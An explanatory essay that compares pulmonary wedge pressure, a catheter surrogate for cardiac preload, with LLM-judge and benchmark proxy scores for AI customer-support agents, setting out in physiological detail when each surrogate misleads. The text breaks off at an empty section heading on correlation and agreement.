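# Surrogate measures that fail under particular conditions: wedge pressure in cardiology and proxy scores in AI evaluation

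## Preload, wedge pressure and AI proxy scores: the question of transfer

A surrogate measure estimates a target that people do not measure directly. A well-studied example in cardiology is pulmonary wedge pressure, a catheter reading that clinicians use to infer how full the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) is before it contracts. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on proxy scores, such as benchmark results and ratings, to estimate how good or safe a system is. Both kinds of surrogate can misestimate their targets. Physiologists can identify many of the circumstances in which wedge pressure does so, and they have ways to check for them. AI evaluators began this work more recently, which raises the question of how much of the cardiologists' practice they could adopt.

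### A patient in shock

Suppose a patient in a cardiac intensive care unit has low blood pressure, cold hands and almost no urine output two days after a heart attack. The patient is in shock, which *A Physiologic Approach to Hemodynamic Monitoring and Optimizing Oxygen Delivery* (Russell, Rivers and colleagues, 2020) defines as oxygen delivery too low for the body's demand. The first round of treatment has not reversed it. The heart is weak, but the patient may also be short of fluid, so the clinician has to decide whether to give more.

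The argument for giving fluid rests on the Frank-Starling relation, which holds that, up to a limit, heart muscle contracts more forcefully the more it is stretched beforehand. The stretch of the muscle fibres at the end of filling is called preload. When more blood returns to the heart, the fibres lengthen and the ventricle ejects more blood with the next beat (its stroke volume rises). *Echocardiographic Assessment of Left and Right Ventricular Systolic Function Beyond Ejection Fraction* explains that lengthening a sarcomere, the contractile unit of the fibre, from about 1.8 to 2.2 micrometres improves the overlap between its two kinds of filament, so that more cross-bridges form and pull. Lengthening also makes the filaments more sensitive to calcium, which triggers contraction. Past the best length, the overlap shrinks and extra stretch adds no force.

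A plot of stroke volume against preload therefore climbs steeply and then flattens. Clinicians usually call a patient "fluid responsive" if a bolus, a quick infusion typically of more than 250 mL, raises stroke volume by over 10%. Suppose this patient ejects 50 mL a beat at 100 beats a minute, or 5 litres a minute. On the steep part of the curve, a bolus might raise that to 56 mL and 5.6 litres. On the flat part, output would barely change, and *Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring in Critically Ill Patients* warns that the bolus can do harm by raising filling pressures and overloading the patient with fluid. The whole curve lies lower in a failing heart, so even a clinician who knew the preload exactly would still need to know where it fell on this patient's curve.

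Clinicians measure wedge pressure with a pulmonary artery catheter. An operator threads the catheter through a large vein, usually in the neck, then through the right side of the heart into the pulmonary artery, and inflates a balloon at its tip to block one branch. A column of blood beyond the balloon connects the tip to the left atrium, the chamber that fills the left ventricle. The wedge pressure is the pressure measured at the tip. *Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring in Acute Heart Failure and Cardiogenic Shock* (Baldetti, Cosenza and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a surrogate for both left atrial pressure and the pressure in the left ventricle at the end of filling. The paper gives a reference range of 6 to 12 mmHg, along with a looser limit of 18 mmHg from a working group on cardiogenic shock, which is shock caused by a failing heart.

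A wedge pressure of 15 mmHg is above one published limit and below another. The clinician still has to infer volume from pressure and stretch from volume, then guess from the stretch what fluid would do.

*Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* reports that use of pulmonary artery catheters in the United States peaked at 1.2 million in 2001, then fell by about 90% in several settings over fifteen years, while large randomised trials reported no benefit to patients. For cardiogenic shock, the American guidance summarised in *Evolving Evidence-Driven Strategies in Cardiogenic Shock Management* says only that clinicians may consider a catheter, whereas Baldetti and colleagues recommend one for every overt case. The European intensive care society's *ESICM guidelines on circulatory shock and hemodynamic monitoring 2025* suggests ultrasound as the first imaging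 method for identifying the type of shock. To predict the response to fluid, it recommends dynamic variables, which track how the circulation reacts to a change, over static markers of preload. So the clinical practice that AI evaluators might borrow includes relying much less on the surrogate.

### In what sense preload is unmeasurable

Introductory accounts often justify wedge pressure with the overly strong claim that nobody can measure preload in a living heart. The extent of the error matters for the comparison with AI.

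Part of the trouble is that "preload" has several meanings. In *Presentation of preload and afterload to isolated heart preparations*, Mhandu, Pham and colleagues (2026) found physiologists using it for the strain on relaxed muscle fibres, for the volume of the filled left ventricle, and for the force or pressure that does the stretching. In a strip of isolated muscle, an experimenter can measure fibre length. In an animal's heart outside the body, the experimenter can put a water-filled balloon into the left ventricle, set its volume with a syringe and record the pressure at each step. This shows how volume and pressure are related, which a clinician has to guess from only one of them. Sarcomeres can even be measured in the beating heart of a living animal. In *Revealing the nanometric structural changes in myocardial infarction models*, researchers injected dyes into mice, imaged the muscle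 cells at high magnification, and found sarcomeres of about 2.08 micrometres when the heart relaxed and 1.81 when it contracted. Clinicians can't do this to a patient in shock, so sarcomere length remains a research measurement.

Russell and colleagues call left ventricular end-diastolic volume, the volume at the end of filling, the reference standard for preload. Ultrasound can estimate it. The operator finds a view that shows all four chambers, picks the frame at the end of filling, and traces the inner wall of the left ventricle, and a formula converts the outline into a volume. The result depends on the operator's skill and holds for only one moment, so someone has to repeat the work after each treatment. *Foundations and Advancements in Hemodynamic Monitoring* notes that clinicians therefore use pressures instead, though these may not be entirely accurate.

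When a target is expensive to measure, people can still measure it occasionally to check the surrogate, which they cannot do when the target is unmeasurable. Such reference measurements have errors too. *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice* compared end-diastolic volumes from ultrasound with those from magnetic resonance imaging. The two sets correlated at 0.937, so ultrasound ranked the patients in nearly the right order, but many of its values were wrong, and they were 44.3 mL lower on average.

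### A support agent and its judged quality

The AI case for comparison with the patient comes from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which examines when a company may release a change to an AI product without first trying it on users. A company runs a customer-support agent built on a large language model (LLM). Before releasing a new version, it has the agent answer a sample of tickets and scores each reply on whether it resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. But the company wants the customer's problem to be gone, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. A customer may write again within that time even if the reply satisfies the policy and reads well.

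The scorer in such a set-up is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs against written criteria. A judge can grade thousands of conversations and assess qualities that no simple rule captures, but it has known biases. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a report from the digital bank Nubank, lists a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of answers, and a tendency to favour the judge's own output.

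How a proxy score comes together is partly a matter of choice. In the complaint-handling benchmark of *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a model grades each conversation from 1 to 5 on the handling of the customer (*J*int), on the process (*J*pro) and on the fairness of the outcome (*J*dis), and "resolution quality" is the plain average:

*Q* = (*J*int + *J*pro + *J*dis) / 3

An agent that scores 5 for manners, 5 for process and 2 for outcome averages 4, the same as one that scores 4 on all three, though the first would be worse for a customer who wanted a refund. Scores also depend on the judge. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), five judges scored the same models, and one, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average marks than the other four on every dimension. Because the benchmark converts those marks into a pass or a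 fail at a threshold, a lenient judge can pass an agent that a strict one would fail. Like the 44 mL error in the ultrasound comparison, this is a shift in level that may leave the order of the cases largely unchanged.

The support agent's target is more like ventricular volume than sarcomere length, because the company can observe it by releasing the agent to real customers and waiting a week. With the proxy score, the company can avoid the wait and avoid exposing customers to a bad version.

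### Three uses of a surrogate

The harm from a shift in level depends on what the number is used for. Surrogates have three uses that are easy to confuse.

| Use | In medicine | For a support agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a state in one case | Is this patient's ventricle underfilled? | Did this conversation solve this customer's problem? | Small differences from a reference measurement, case by case |
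| Ranking | Which patients have the larger ventricles? | Which of these models resolves the most tickets? | Nearly the same order on surrogate and target |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Will a drug that improves the surrogate prolong life? | Will a new prompt raise the resolution rate? | Many past changes, with their effects on both surrogate and target |

Clinicians use wedge pressure to estimate a patient's state. That makes it a monitoring biomarker, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines as one measured repeatedly to assess a condition. A surrogate endpoint is an outcome that a clinical trial uses in place of a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions, or survives", because investigators expect an effect on it to predict an effect on the outcome that matters. Trials of drugs to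 prevent stroke use blood pressure in this way. The same measurement can serve both purposes. If investigators took a fall in wedge pressure as proof that a new heart drug saves lives, they would be using it as a surrogate endpoint, and its accuracy in estimating a patient's state would not justify that use.

AI developers mix these uses of a measure more freely. Schultzberg points out that they usually validate a score by checking whether an automated judge agrees with people about single outputs, or whether a benchmark ranks models in the order people prefer. Neither check shows whether past changes in the score went with changes in the outcome, which is the evidence needed to decide whether to release a change. Statisticians call this relationship trial-level surrogacy.

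Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence of that sort. They released ten successive versions of an agent that answers questions about missing bank cards, and compared each with the original system. Versions with lower failure rates, as scored by the judges, had more satisfied customers. The two best cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37, while a version that barely improved on the judges' criteria had little effect on satisfaction. This is encouraging, but it covers only ten versions of one agent at one company. The team also used the judges' scores to discard unpromising versions before release, so the study doesn't show whether customers would have disliked those too. Customer satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of whether problems were solved. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise an agent's satisfaction score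 by passing the hard cases to human staff.

### What could transfer

"Transfer" from cardiology to AI evaluation might mean any of four things, and one may succeed where another fails.

Transfer might mean applying the same logic for choosing a surrogate, which is to measure something easy to read that has a physical or causal tie to the target. Blood and the elastic wall of the ventricle tie wedge pressure to filling. A judge's score is less closely tied to whether a problem was solved, since the judge sees the conversation and the solution often happens after it. Developers also revise agents to raise their scores, whereas a heart does not adapt to the catheter.

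The habit of listing validity conditions, the circumstances that must hold for a surrogate to track its target, might transfer from cardiology to AI evaluation. Russell and colleagues give a short list for central venous pressure, a related reading from the right side of the heart: normal compliance (a right ventricle of ordinary stretchiness), no disease of the lung's vessels, no valve disease and no failure of the left ventricle. These conditions do not apply to software, but a first list for an AI support agent could require that the test tickets resemble the live ones and that the judge is as accurate on the new version's replies as on the old one's.

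Checks are a third candidate, and cardiology has them at more than one level. Before trusting a pressure reading, staff flush the line and watch the trace. If the trace doesn't oscillate afterwards, the tubing is damping the signal, and if it oscillates too many times, the tubing is exaggerating it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group would count this as analytical validation, which tests technical performance, and separates it from clinical validation, which tests whether the measure captures what it should. At Nubank, rewriting the instructions for two judge models, GPT-5 and o3, brought them to near-perfect agreement on one criterion (a Cohen's kappa of 0.950, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). The smaller model that did the scoring matched the majority verdict of three human analysts on that criterion in 82% of cases. Agreement between judges, like the flush, is a check on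 the instrument, and even the analysts' verdicts don't measure what happened to the customer.

Statistical methods come last, and they are what AI researchers have borrowed so far, from clinical trials rather than bedside practice. Schultzberg adapts the theory of surrogate endpoints to the release of software changes. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) adapts it to experiments in which language models stand in for human participants. It concludes that the correctness of such experiments rests on assumptions, that past data can refute some of these assumptions but confirm none, and that no one can verify the surrogate is valid for a novel treatment. The comparison with wedge pressure is an analogy with no such theory behind it, so each part needs its own argument.

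*Echocardiographic Assessment of Preload Responsiveness in Critically Ill Patients* cites several studies in which neither wedge pressure nor central venous pressure predicted how healthy volunteers would respond to fluid. These findings are a reason to test a premise of the analogy with AI evaluation. People who present wedge pressure as a model surrogate tend to say that it is valid in healthy patients and fails in recognisable disease, which implies that AI evaluators need to find the equivalent of health for their proxy scores. Wedge pressure might still track filling in a normal heart, since predicting a response to fluid is harder than estimating volume, but this would need to be measured.

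## How wedge pressure is used to infer preload, and what breaks the inference

A clinician who estimates preload from a wedge pressure makes four inferences in a row. The first is from the pressure at the catheter tip to the pressure in the left atrium, and the second from there to the pressure in the left ventricle at the end of filling (left ventricular end-diastolic pressure, or LVEDP). From LVEDP the clinician infers left ventricular end-diastolic volume (LVEDV), and from the volume, the stretch of the muscle fibres:

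wedge pressure → left atrial pressure → LVEDP → LVEDV → fibre stretch

Singh, Kuschner and Lighthall (2011), in *Perioperative Intravascular Fluid Assessment and Monitoring*, treat the three pressures as proportional provided that the catheter tip lies in a suitable part of the lung and the mitral valve, between the left atrium and the left ventricle, is healthy. Inferring volume and stretch from pressure requires further conditions. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and two failures that bias the reading in opposite directions can produce a correct reading by chance.

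### From the catheter tip to the left atrium

Blood loses pressure to friction only while it flows, so when the balloon stops the flow in one branch of the pulmonary artery, the pressure evens out through the capillaries beyond it. According to Kularatne, Gerges and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Clinical Classification and Hemodynamic Definitions of Pulmonary Hypertension*, the catheter then registers roughly the pressure in a pulmonary vein of the same size as the blocked artery. The pressure normally drops very little between that vein and the left atrium. The signal arrives late and blunted because it travels back through the vessels of the lung. Bootsma, Boerma and colleagues (2021), in *The contemporary pulmonary artery catheter. Part 1*, warn that the reading can considerably understate the peaks of atrial pressure.

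All this requires an unbroken column of blood. The lung's capillaries run through the walls of the alveoli, the small air sacs, and air pressure can squeeze them shut. Gravity makes blood pressure lower at the top of an upright lung than at its base, while the air pressure is much the same throughout. In 1964 the physiologist John West divided the lung into three zones according to which pressure is highest:

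- Zone 1, at the top: alveolar pressure exceeds both arterial and venous pressure.
- Zone 2, in the middle: arterial pressure exceeds alveolar pressure, which exceeds venous pressure.
- Zone 3, at the base: arterial and venous pressure both exceed alveolar pressure.

In zone 3 the capillaries stay open, but in zone 2 blood gets through only because arterial pressure exceeds alveolar pressure, and flow does not depend on venous pressure. *Venous congestion from a vascular waterfall perspective* compares this to a waterfall, where the level of the pool below does not affect how fast water goes over the edge. Once a balloon cuts off the arterial pressure, the air closes the capillaries and the catheter measures alveolar pressure. The reading is too high because alveolar pressure in zones 1 and 2 is by definition above venous pressure.

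The zone boundaries move when the pressures that define them change. Ventilators often maintain some pressure in the lungs at the end of each breath out, called positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), to stop the alveoli collapsing. Patients with obstructed airways can build up a similar pressure without a ventilator, because they begin the next breath before their lungs have emptied. Either effect raises alveolar pressure and shrinks zone 3. By West's definitions, low blood volume should shrink it too, because it lowers the pressure in the veins.

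Suppose a patient's pulmonary venous pressure is 8 mmHg and the ventilator applies a PEEP of 15 cmH₂O, which is about 11 mmHg. If all of it reaches the alveoli around the catheter tip, the wedge pressure will read about 11. If the patient then bleeds and venous pressure falls to 5, the reading may stay at 11. Low blood volume is one of the main things clinicians hope to detect with the catheter, and here it makes the error larger.

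A poorly seated balloon can also distort the reading. In patients with high pulmonary artery pressure, the balloon may not block the vessel completely, so some arterial pressure leaks through and the reading is too high. If the balloon inflates unevenly, it can press the catheter tip against the vessel wall. The catheter then measures the pressure of its own flushing system, which builds up behind the blocked opening. Disease can also obstruct the column of blood beyond the catheter. Bootsma and colleagues list pulmonary veno-occlusive disease, which narrows the small veins of the lung, as a cause of overestimation.

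### From the left atrium to the left ventricle

At the end of filling, the mitral valve is open and little blood is moving through it, so the pressures on its two sides should be nearly equal. A narrowed valve (mitral stenosis) prevents this because the atrium needs extra pressure to push blood through, and the wedge pressure rises with it. Smiseth, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Left ventricular diastolic dysfunction in non-myocardial disorders*, note that the ventricle fills normally in most patients whose stenosis comes from rheumatic disease. A high wedge pressure in these patients therefore reflects the narrowed valve rather than a problem with the ventricle.

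A leaking mitral valve (mitral regurgitation) also makes the reading too high. Each contraction of the ventricle pushes some blood back into the atrium, causing a tall pressure wave, the v-wave, well before the ventricle next finishes filling. Most monitors display the average pressure over the whole beat, so the v-wave raises the reading. Manzi, Sperandeo and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary Evidence and Practice on Right Heart Catheterization*, advise reading the a-wave instead, the smaller rise when the atrium contracts at the end of filling.

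Which part of the trace to read depends on what the clinician wants to estimate. *The haemodynamic assessment of patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension* recommends the pressure at the end of filling as the closest match to LVEDP. *Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension in the Elderly* favours the mean pressure for estimating pressure in the pulmonary veins, because the v-wave reaches them too. A clinician who uses the mean to estimate preload will overestimate it whenever the v-wave is large.

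A fast heart rate gives the two chambers less time to reach the same pressure. At 60 beats a minute, each beat lasts 1,000 milliseconds. If contraction takes 300 milliseconds, the ventricle has 700 to relax and fill. At 120 beats a minute, each beat lasts 500 milliseconds. If contraction shortens only to 250, the ventricle has 250 left to relax and fill, almost two thirds less than before. These figures are illustrative, but *Diastolic Heart Failure Mechanisms and Assessment Revisited* (Pai and Varadarajan, 2024) confirms that a faster rate shortens filling much more than contraction. The next contraction may begin while blood is still moving from atrium to ventricle and atrial pressure is still higher than ventricular pressure. Bootsma and colleagues accordingly list a fast heart rate as a cause of overestimation.

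In some conditions, the wedge pressure is lower than LVEDP. When the aortic valve leaks, the ventricle fills from the aorta as well as the atrium, and LVEDP can rise above atrial pressure. When the ventricle is stiff, the atrium's contraction at the end of filling sharply raises ventricular pressure just before the ventricle contracts. Atrial pressure averaged over the whole beat reflects little of that rise.

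One patient can have several of these problems. *The uses of right heart catheterization in cardio-pulmonary disease* (Katbamna, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that wedge pressure tends to underestimate LVEDP in older people and to overestimate it in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in which the atrium no longer contracts as a unit. Atrial fibrillation is common in older people, so for many patients these tendencies do not predict whether wedge pressure will be too high or too low. The errors can be large. *Poor Agreement between Pulmonary Capillary Wedge Pressure and Left Ventricular End-Diastolic Pressure* (Bitar, Selej and colleagues, 2014) found that the two pressures differed by more than 5 mmHg in 42.6% of 101 American veterans.

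### From pressure to volume

Even with a perfect measurement of LVEDP, the clinician would still have to convert it into a volume. The conversion depends on compliance, the change in a chamber's volume per unit change in pressure:

*C* = Δ*V* / Δ*P*

Rearranging this gives Δ*V* = *C* × Δ*P*. To calculate the rise in volume from the rise in pressure, a clinician must know or assume *C*. In a hypothetical example, a fluid bolus raises LVEDP from 10 to 15 mmHg in each of two patients.

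| | Normal ventricle | Stiff ventricle |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in pressure (Δ*P*) | 5 mmHg | 5 mmHg |
| Average compliance over that range (*C*) | 4 mL per mmHg | 1 mL per mmHg |
| Rise in volume (Δ*V*) | 20 mL | 5 mL |

The two responses look identical on the monitor, though one ventricle has taken in four times as much extra blood as the other. Adding 20 mL to the stiff ventricle would raise its pressure by at least 20 mmHg, to 30 mmHg or more. That pressure would back up into the lungs, where it can force fluid out of the capillaries and into the air spaces.

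Compliance also varies within a single heart. A ventricle gets harder to stretch as it fills, so a plot of pressure against volume curves upwards. Researchers often describe the curve with an exponential equation:

*P* = *P*₀*e*^(*βV*)

Here *P*₀ is the pressure that the curve gives at zero volume, and *β* is a constant that is larger for a stiffer chamber. The slope of this curve at any point is *βP*. Compliance is the inverse of the slope, so:

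*C* = 1 / (*βP*)

For a ventricle with a *β* of 0.02 per mL, compliance is 5 mL per mmHg at a pressure of 10 mmHg but only 2.5 at 20 mmHg. A 2 mmHg rise therefore corresponds to about 10 mL of extra volume at the lower pressure and about 5 mL at the higher one, though the muscle has not changed. Smiseth (2017), in *Evaluation of left ventricular diastolic function*, notes that giving fluid to an entirely normal ventricle reduces its compliance. The volume change that corresponds to a given pressure rise therefore varies even in a healthy heart.

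Disease shifts or steepens the whole curve. The causes of low compliance that Pai and Varadarajan list include age, thickening of the heart muscle, scarring, and disorders that deposit foreign material in the muscle. High blood pressure and a narrowed aortic valve thicken the muscle over time. Replacing the valve relieves the load at once, but Smiseth and colleagues explain that the scar tissue takes much longer to recede, so the ventricle can stay stiff after a successful operation.

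This is a serious problem for the patient in shock two days after a heart attack, because a heart attack can stiffen the left ventricle. Russell and colleagues point out that pressure in a stiff ventricle can be high even when the patient is short of blood. A reading of 15 mmHg might therefore come from a well-filled ventricle of normal compliance or from a stiff, underfilled one, and only the patient with the stiff ventricle is likely to need fluid. A clinician who assumes normal compliance will tend to withhold fluid from both. A stiff ventricle also makes the averaged wedge pressure underestimate LVEDP. This error is in the opposite direction, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

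Stiffness can change within minutes, too. Smiseth and colleagues describe experiments on hearts with left bundle branch block, an electrical conduction fault that makes parts of the left ventricle contract late. The fault had little effect on filling pressures at the resting heart rate. When the researchers paced the hearts faster, the late part of the wall was still relaxing while the ventricle filled, so filling it to a given volume took more pressure. This has yet to be studied in patients. If it happens in them, a fast heart rate would disturb the inference from pressure to volume as well as the inference from atrial to ventricular pressure.

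### The pressure outside the heart

The wall of the ventricle stretches in response to the difference between the pressures inside and outside it, which physiologists call the transmural pressure:

transmural filling pressure = LVEDP − pressure in the pericardium

A catheter system measures the pressure inside the heart relative to atmospheric pressure, so it gives the transmural pressure only if the pressure in the pericardium, the sac around the heart, is close to atmospheric. Pai and Varadarajan give the example of cardiac tamponade, in which fluid collects in the sac and compresses the heart. With nothing pressing on the heart, an LVEDP of 15 mmHg gives a transmural pressure of 15 mmHg. If the pressure in the sac rises to 15 mmHg, LVEDP has to reach 30 mmHg for the ventricle to fill to the same extent.

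Researchers differ on how often this matters. Pai and Varadarajan take the normal pressure in the sac to be atmospheric, and Bootsma and colleagues also put it at zero. But Smiseth and colleagues cite measurements made during heart surgery with a flat, fluid-filled balloon between the heart and the sac. In those patients, the outside pressure may have accounted for 40 to 50% of the pressure in the filling left ventricle. That figure may not apply to healthy people, and the share in chronic heart failure is unknown. Still, zero seems too low for patients with wedge catheters, because they resemble surgical patients more than healthy people.

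The sac around the heart stretches very little, so when one chamber expands, the others have less room. When the right ventricle swells suddenly, for example because a clot has blocked the arteries of the lung, the pressure in the sac rises and squeezes the left ventricle. The left ventricle's pressure can then rise while its volume falls.

Drugs that act on blood vessels can produce misleading changes in the same way. In a study of dogs with high filling pressures, nitroprusside, which widens blood vessels, lowered the pressure in the left ventricle at any given size, and angiotensin, which narrows them, raised it. The curves looked as though nitroprusside had made the muscle more compliant and angiotensin had made it less so. Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers subtracted the pressure in the sac around the heart, which suggests that the drugs had moved blood into or out of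 the chest and changed how hard the sac pressed on the heart. Smiseth reports that in patients with heart failure, drugs that widen blood vessels can cut LVEDP sharply while LVEDV changes little or not at all. These findings are a reason for caution about trends in one patient's readings, which some clinicians trust even though they distrust single readings.

Mechanical ventilation is a more common source of outside pressure. In six patients who had just had heart surgery, each increase in PEEP raised the wedge pressure but reduced the transmural pressure and the cross-section of the left ventricle, so wedge pressure rose as preload fell. *The effects of positive end-expiratory pressure on cardiac function* (Berger, Wigger and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder effect in 25 patients who were having their coronary arteries examined and had at most mild problems with filling. The patients breathed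 through a tight mask at a PEEP of 0, 5 and 10 cmH₂O. Between the lowest and highest settings, wedge pressure rose from 9.4 to 11.9 mmHg, but the volume of the filled ventricle did not change significantly. Pressure in the oesophagus, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the pressure around the heart, rose from 7.4 to 10.2 mmHg, enough to explain the whole increase in wedge pressure.

The two studies had different results on whether PEEP reduced ventricular volume, perhaps because their patients and ventilation methods differed. In both, a clinician who took the higher wedge pressure as a sign of greater ventricular filling would have been mistaken.

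Clinicians have several ways to correct for PEEP. A common formula assumes that half of it reaches the heart:

corrected pressure = measured pressure − 0.5 × (PEEP / 1.36)

Dividing by 1.36 converts centimetres of water to millimetres of mercury. With a measured pressure of 15 mmHg and a PEEP of 10 cmH₂O, the corrected pressure is 11.3 mmHg. But the share of PEEP that reaches the heart depends on how stiff the patient's lungs are, which the formula leaves out. Smiseth instead subtracts the average pressure in the right atrium, which tracks the pressure in the sac around the heart fairly closely. If right atrial pressure were 9 mmHg in the same patient, the estimated transmural pressure would be 6 mmHg. The results differ partly because the first method removes only the pressure that the ventilator adds, while the second is meant to remove everything that presses on the heart. The second method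 subtracts too much when the right side of the heart has thickened, because right atrial pressure then exceeds the pressure in the sac. Smiseth and colleagues add that researchers have yet to establish whether the method is useful for monitoring patients on PEEP.

### From volume to stretch

The last inference, from volume to stretch, gets the least attention, probably because clinicians have no way to check it. The inference holds only if the shape and size of the relaxed heart stay the same.

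A rough estimate of fibre stretch assumes that a ventricle keeps its shape as it fills and that its wall stretches evenly, so volume grows with the cube of fibre length. In the example above, if both ventricles began at 120 mL, the extra 20 mL would lengthen the normal ventricle's fibres by about 5%, taking a sarcomere from 2.0 to roughly 2.1 micrometres. The extra 5 mL would lengthen the stiff ventricle's fibres by a little over 1%. Stretch would therefore differ about fourfold for the same 5 mmHg on the monitor.

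After a heart attack, the damaged and surviving muscle may stretch by different amounts. A ventricle that has grown larger over years, as happens when the aortic valve leaks, can hold far more blood than a normal one without having longer fibres at rest. Judging that patient's preload against the normal range for volume would therefore overestimate it. A change in volume over a few minutes is a safer guide to a change in stretch because the heart has no time to remodel.

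### What the bedside checks test

Clinicians have a well-developed routine for checking a wedge pressure, and most of it concerns the catheter and the first link.

Clinicians first zero the system by opening the transducer, the sensor outside the body, to the air and setting the monitor to read zero. They must also place the transducer level with the heart, because the weight of the fluid in the tubing affects the reading. A transducer 10 cm too low adds about 7 mmHg to every reading, and one 10 cm too high subtracts as much. Conventions for the correct level differ. Bootsma and colleagues put it about 5 cm below the angle of the breastbone, while the European guidance that Manzi and colleagues cite puts it halfway between the breastbone and the bed. In a chest 22 cm deep, those points are about 6 cm apart, which changes the reading by more than 4 mmHg. That is more than the gap between the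 top of the reference range, 12 mmHg, and the 15 mmHg cut-off that Kularatne and colleagues say guidelines use to separate heart disease from lung disease as the cause of high pressure in the pulmonary arteries.

Clinicians then inspect the trace. When the balloon wedges, the low a- and v-waves of the atrium should replace the tall pulse of the pulmonary artery. If those waves are missing, the catheter tip may be in lung zone 1 or 2. A pressure that climbs steadily until someone deflates the balloon suggests that the tip is against the vessel wall.

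The wedge pressure can also be checked against the pressure in the pulmonary artery. Blood flows from the artery towards the atrium, so the wedge pressure should not normally exceed the artery's lowest pressure between beats. Manzi and colleagues allow an excess of 1 to 2 mmHg, or more if the patient has a badly leaking mitral valve or severely congested lungs. *New insights into the mechanisms involved in B-type natriuretic peptide elevation* also required the two pressures to rise by similar amounts when the patient breathed in, as a sign that the catheter tip was not registering alveolar pressure. If doubt remains, the clinician can draw a blood sample through the wedged catheter. Blood from beyond the capillaries has already picked up oxygen, so its oxygen saturation should be above 90 to 95%. The sample has to be drawn gently because forceful suction through a wedged catheter can injure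 the patient.

Clinicians take the reading at the end of a breath out, when the pressure in the chest is usually closest to atmospheric. This limits the effect of breathing but can't remove positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which is still present at that moment. It also works badly in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), because the airways are narrowed and patients with severe disease may still be pushing air out when the next breath begins. *The Challenge to Decide between Pulmonary Hypertension Due to Chronic Lung Disease* reports that the pressure in their chests can then exceed 10 mmHg, particularly during exercise, and recommends averaging the reading over several whole breaths. *Exercise Pulmonary Hypertension and Beyond* notes that recent studies also support averaging for patients with obesity. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because lungs that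 have lost their elasticity keep the average pressure in the chest raised.

The table lists these checks beside the conditions that the inference needs. To apply the cardiologists' practice to a proxy score, an AI evaluator would have to fill in the same columns, and the direction of error would probably be the hardest to determine.

| Validity condition | What breaks it | Error in inferred preload | Bedside check |
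|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer zeroed and level with the heart | Transducer too low or too high | Too high if low, too low if high | Zeroing and levelling |
| Balloon blocks the vessel and leaves the tip free | Partial blockage; tip against the wall | Usually too high | Trace; oxygen saturation |
| Open column of blood to the atrium (zone 3) | PEEP, trapped air, low blood volume | Too high | Trace; comparison with pulmonary artery pressure |
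| Atrial and ventricular pressures equal at the end of filling | Mitral valve disease, fast heart rate | Too high | Trace, in part |
| | Leaking aortic valve | Too low | None |
| Pressure around the heart near atmospheric | PEEP, trapped air, fluid in the sac, swollen right ventricle | Too high | End-expiratory reading, in part |
| Ordinary compliance | Thickened, scarred or damaged muscle | Usually too high | None that measures it |
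| Ordinary relation of volume to stretch | Long-term enlargement | Too high | None |

Most of these failures make the ventricle look fuller than it is. A low wedge pressure is therefore better evidence that the ventricle is underfilled than a high one is that it is full, provided the transducer is correctly leveled and the aortic valve does not leak.

The trace holds some information about compliance. Bootsma and colleagues explain that a stiff left ventricle produces a prominent a-wave because the atrium has to contract against more resistance. A narrowed mitral valve also produces one, but atrial pressure then falls slowly once the valve opens, whereas with a stiff ventricle it falls at the normal rate. An experienced reader might therefore suspect stiffness from the shape of the waves. But a clinician can't tell from the shape how many millilitres correspond to each mmHg, which is the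 figure needed to turn the pressure into a volume. A reading can pass every check on the catheter and still lead to a badly wrong estimate of preload.

Researchers can measure compliance directly, but the procedure is demanding. Berger and colleagues passed a catheter into the left ventricle to record its pressure and volume together. They then inflated a second balloon in the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, which reduced the blood reaching the ventricle, so it filled a little less on each beat. The successive beats traced its curve of pressure against volume. At the bedside, clinicians more often combine wedge pressure with an ultrasound estimate of volume, or skip estimating volume and check whether raising the patient's legs increases the heart's output.

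## Studies comparing wedge pressure with other cardiac measurements

Cardiologists can often tell from physiology whether a wedge pressure is too high or too low, but not by how much. Researchers estimate the size of the error by comparing the wedge pressure with a measurement closer to the target in the same patients. This is often LVEDP (the left ventricle's pressure at the end of filling), which a cardiologist can record directly with a catheter.

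### Two pressures in 101 veterans

Bitar and colleagues searched the records of a veterans' hospital in Indianapolis for patients whose cardiologists had catheterised both sides of the heart between January 2010 and March 2012. They found 112 and excluded 11 for missing data or for either of two known causes of error, a narrowed mitral valve and a heart rate above 130. Of the remaining 101 patients, 94 were men, the average age was 65.5, and about half had heart failure.

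Wedge pressure and left ventricular end-diastolic pressure (LVEDP) had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean all the points lay on a rising straight line. Wedge pressure averaged 2.87 mmHg lower than LVEDP. In about a fifth of the patients, the gap exceeded 10 mmHg, which is wider than the whole reference range for wedge pressure (6 to 12 mmHg).

It is surprising that the wedge pressure was too low on average, since most of the faults that clinicians watch for make it too high. Two things probably lowered it. About half of the patients with ultrasound results had thickened ventricles, and a stiff ventricle makes the averaged wedge pressure lower than LVEDP. The hospital also used machine-averaged wedge pressures instead of readings taken at the end of exhalation, and Bitar and colleagues note that this makes the wedge pressure underestimate LVEDP.

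### Correlation and agreement

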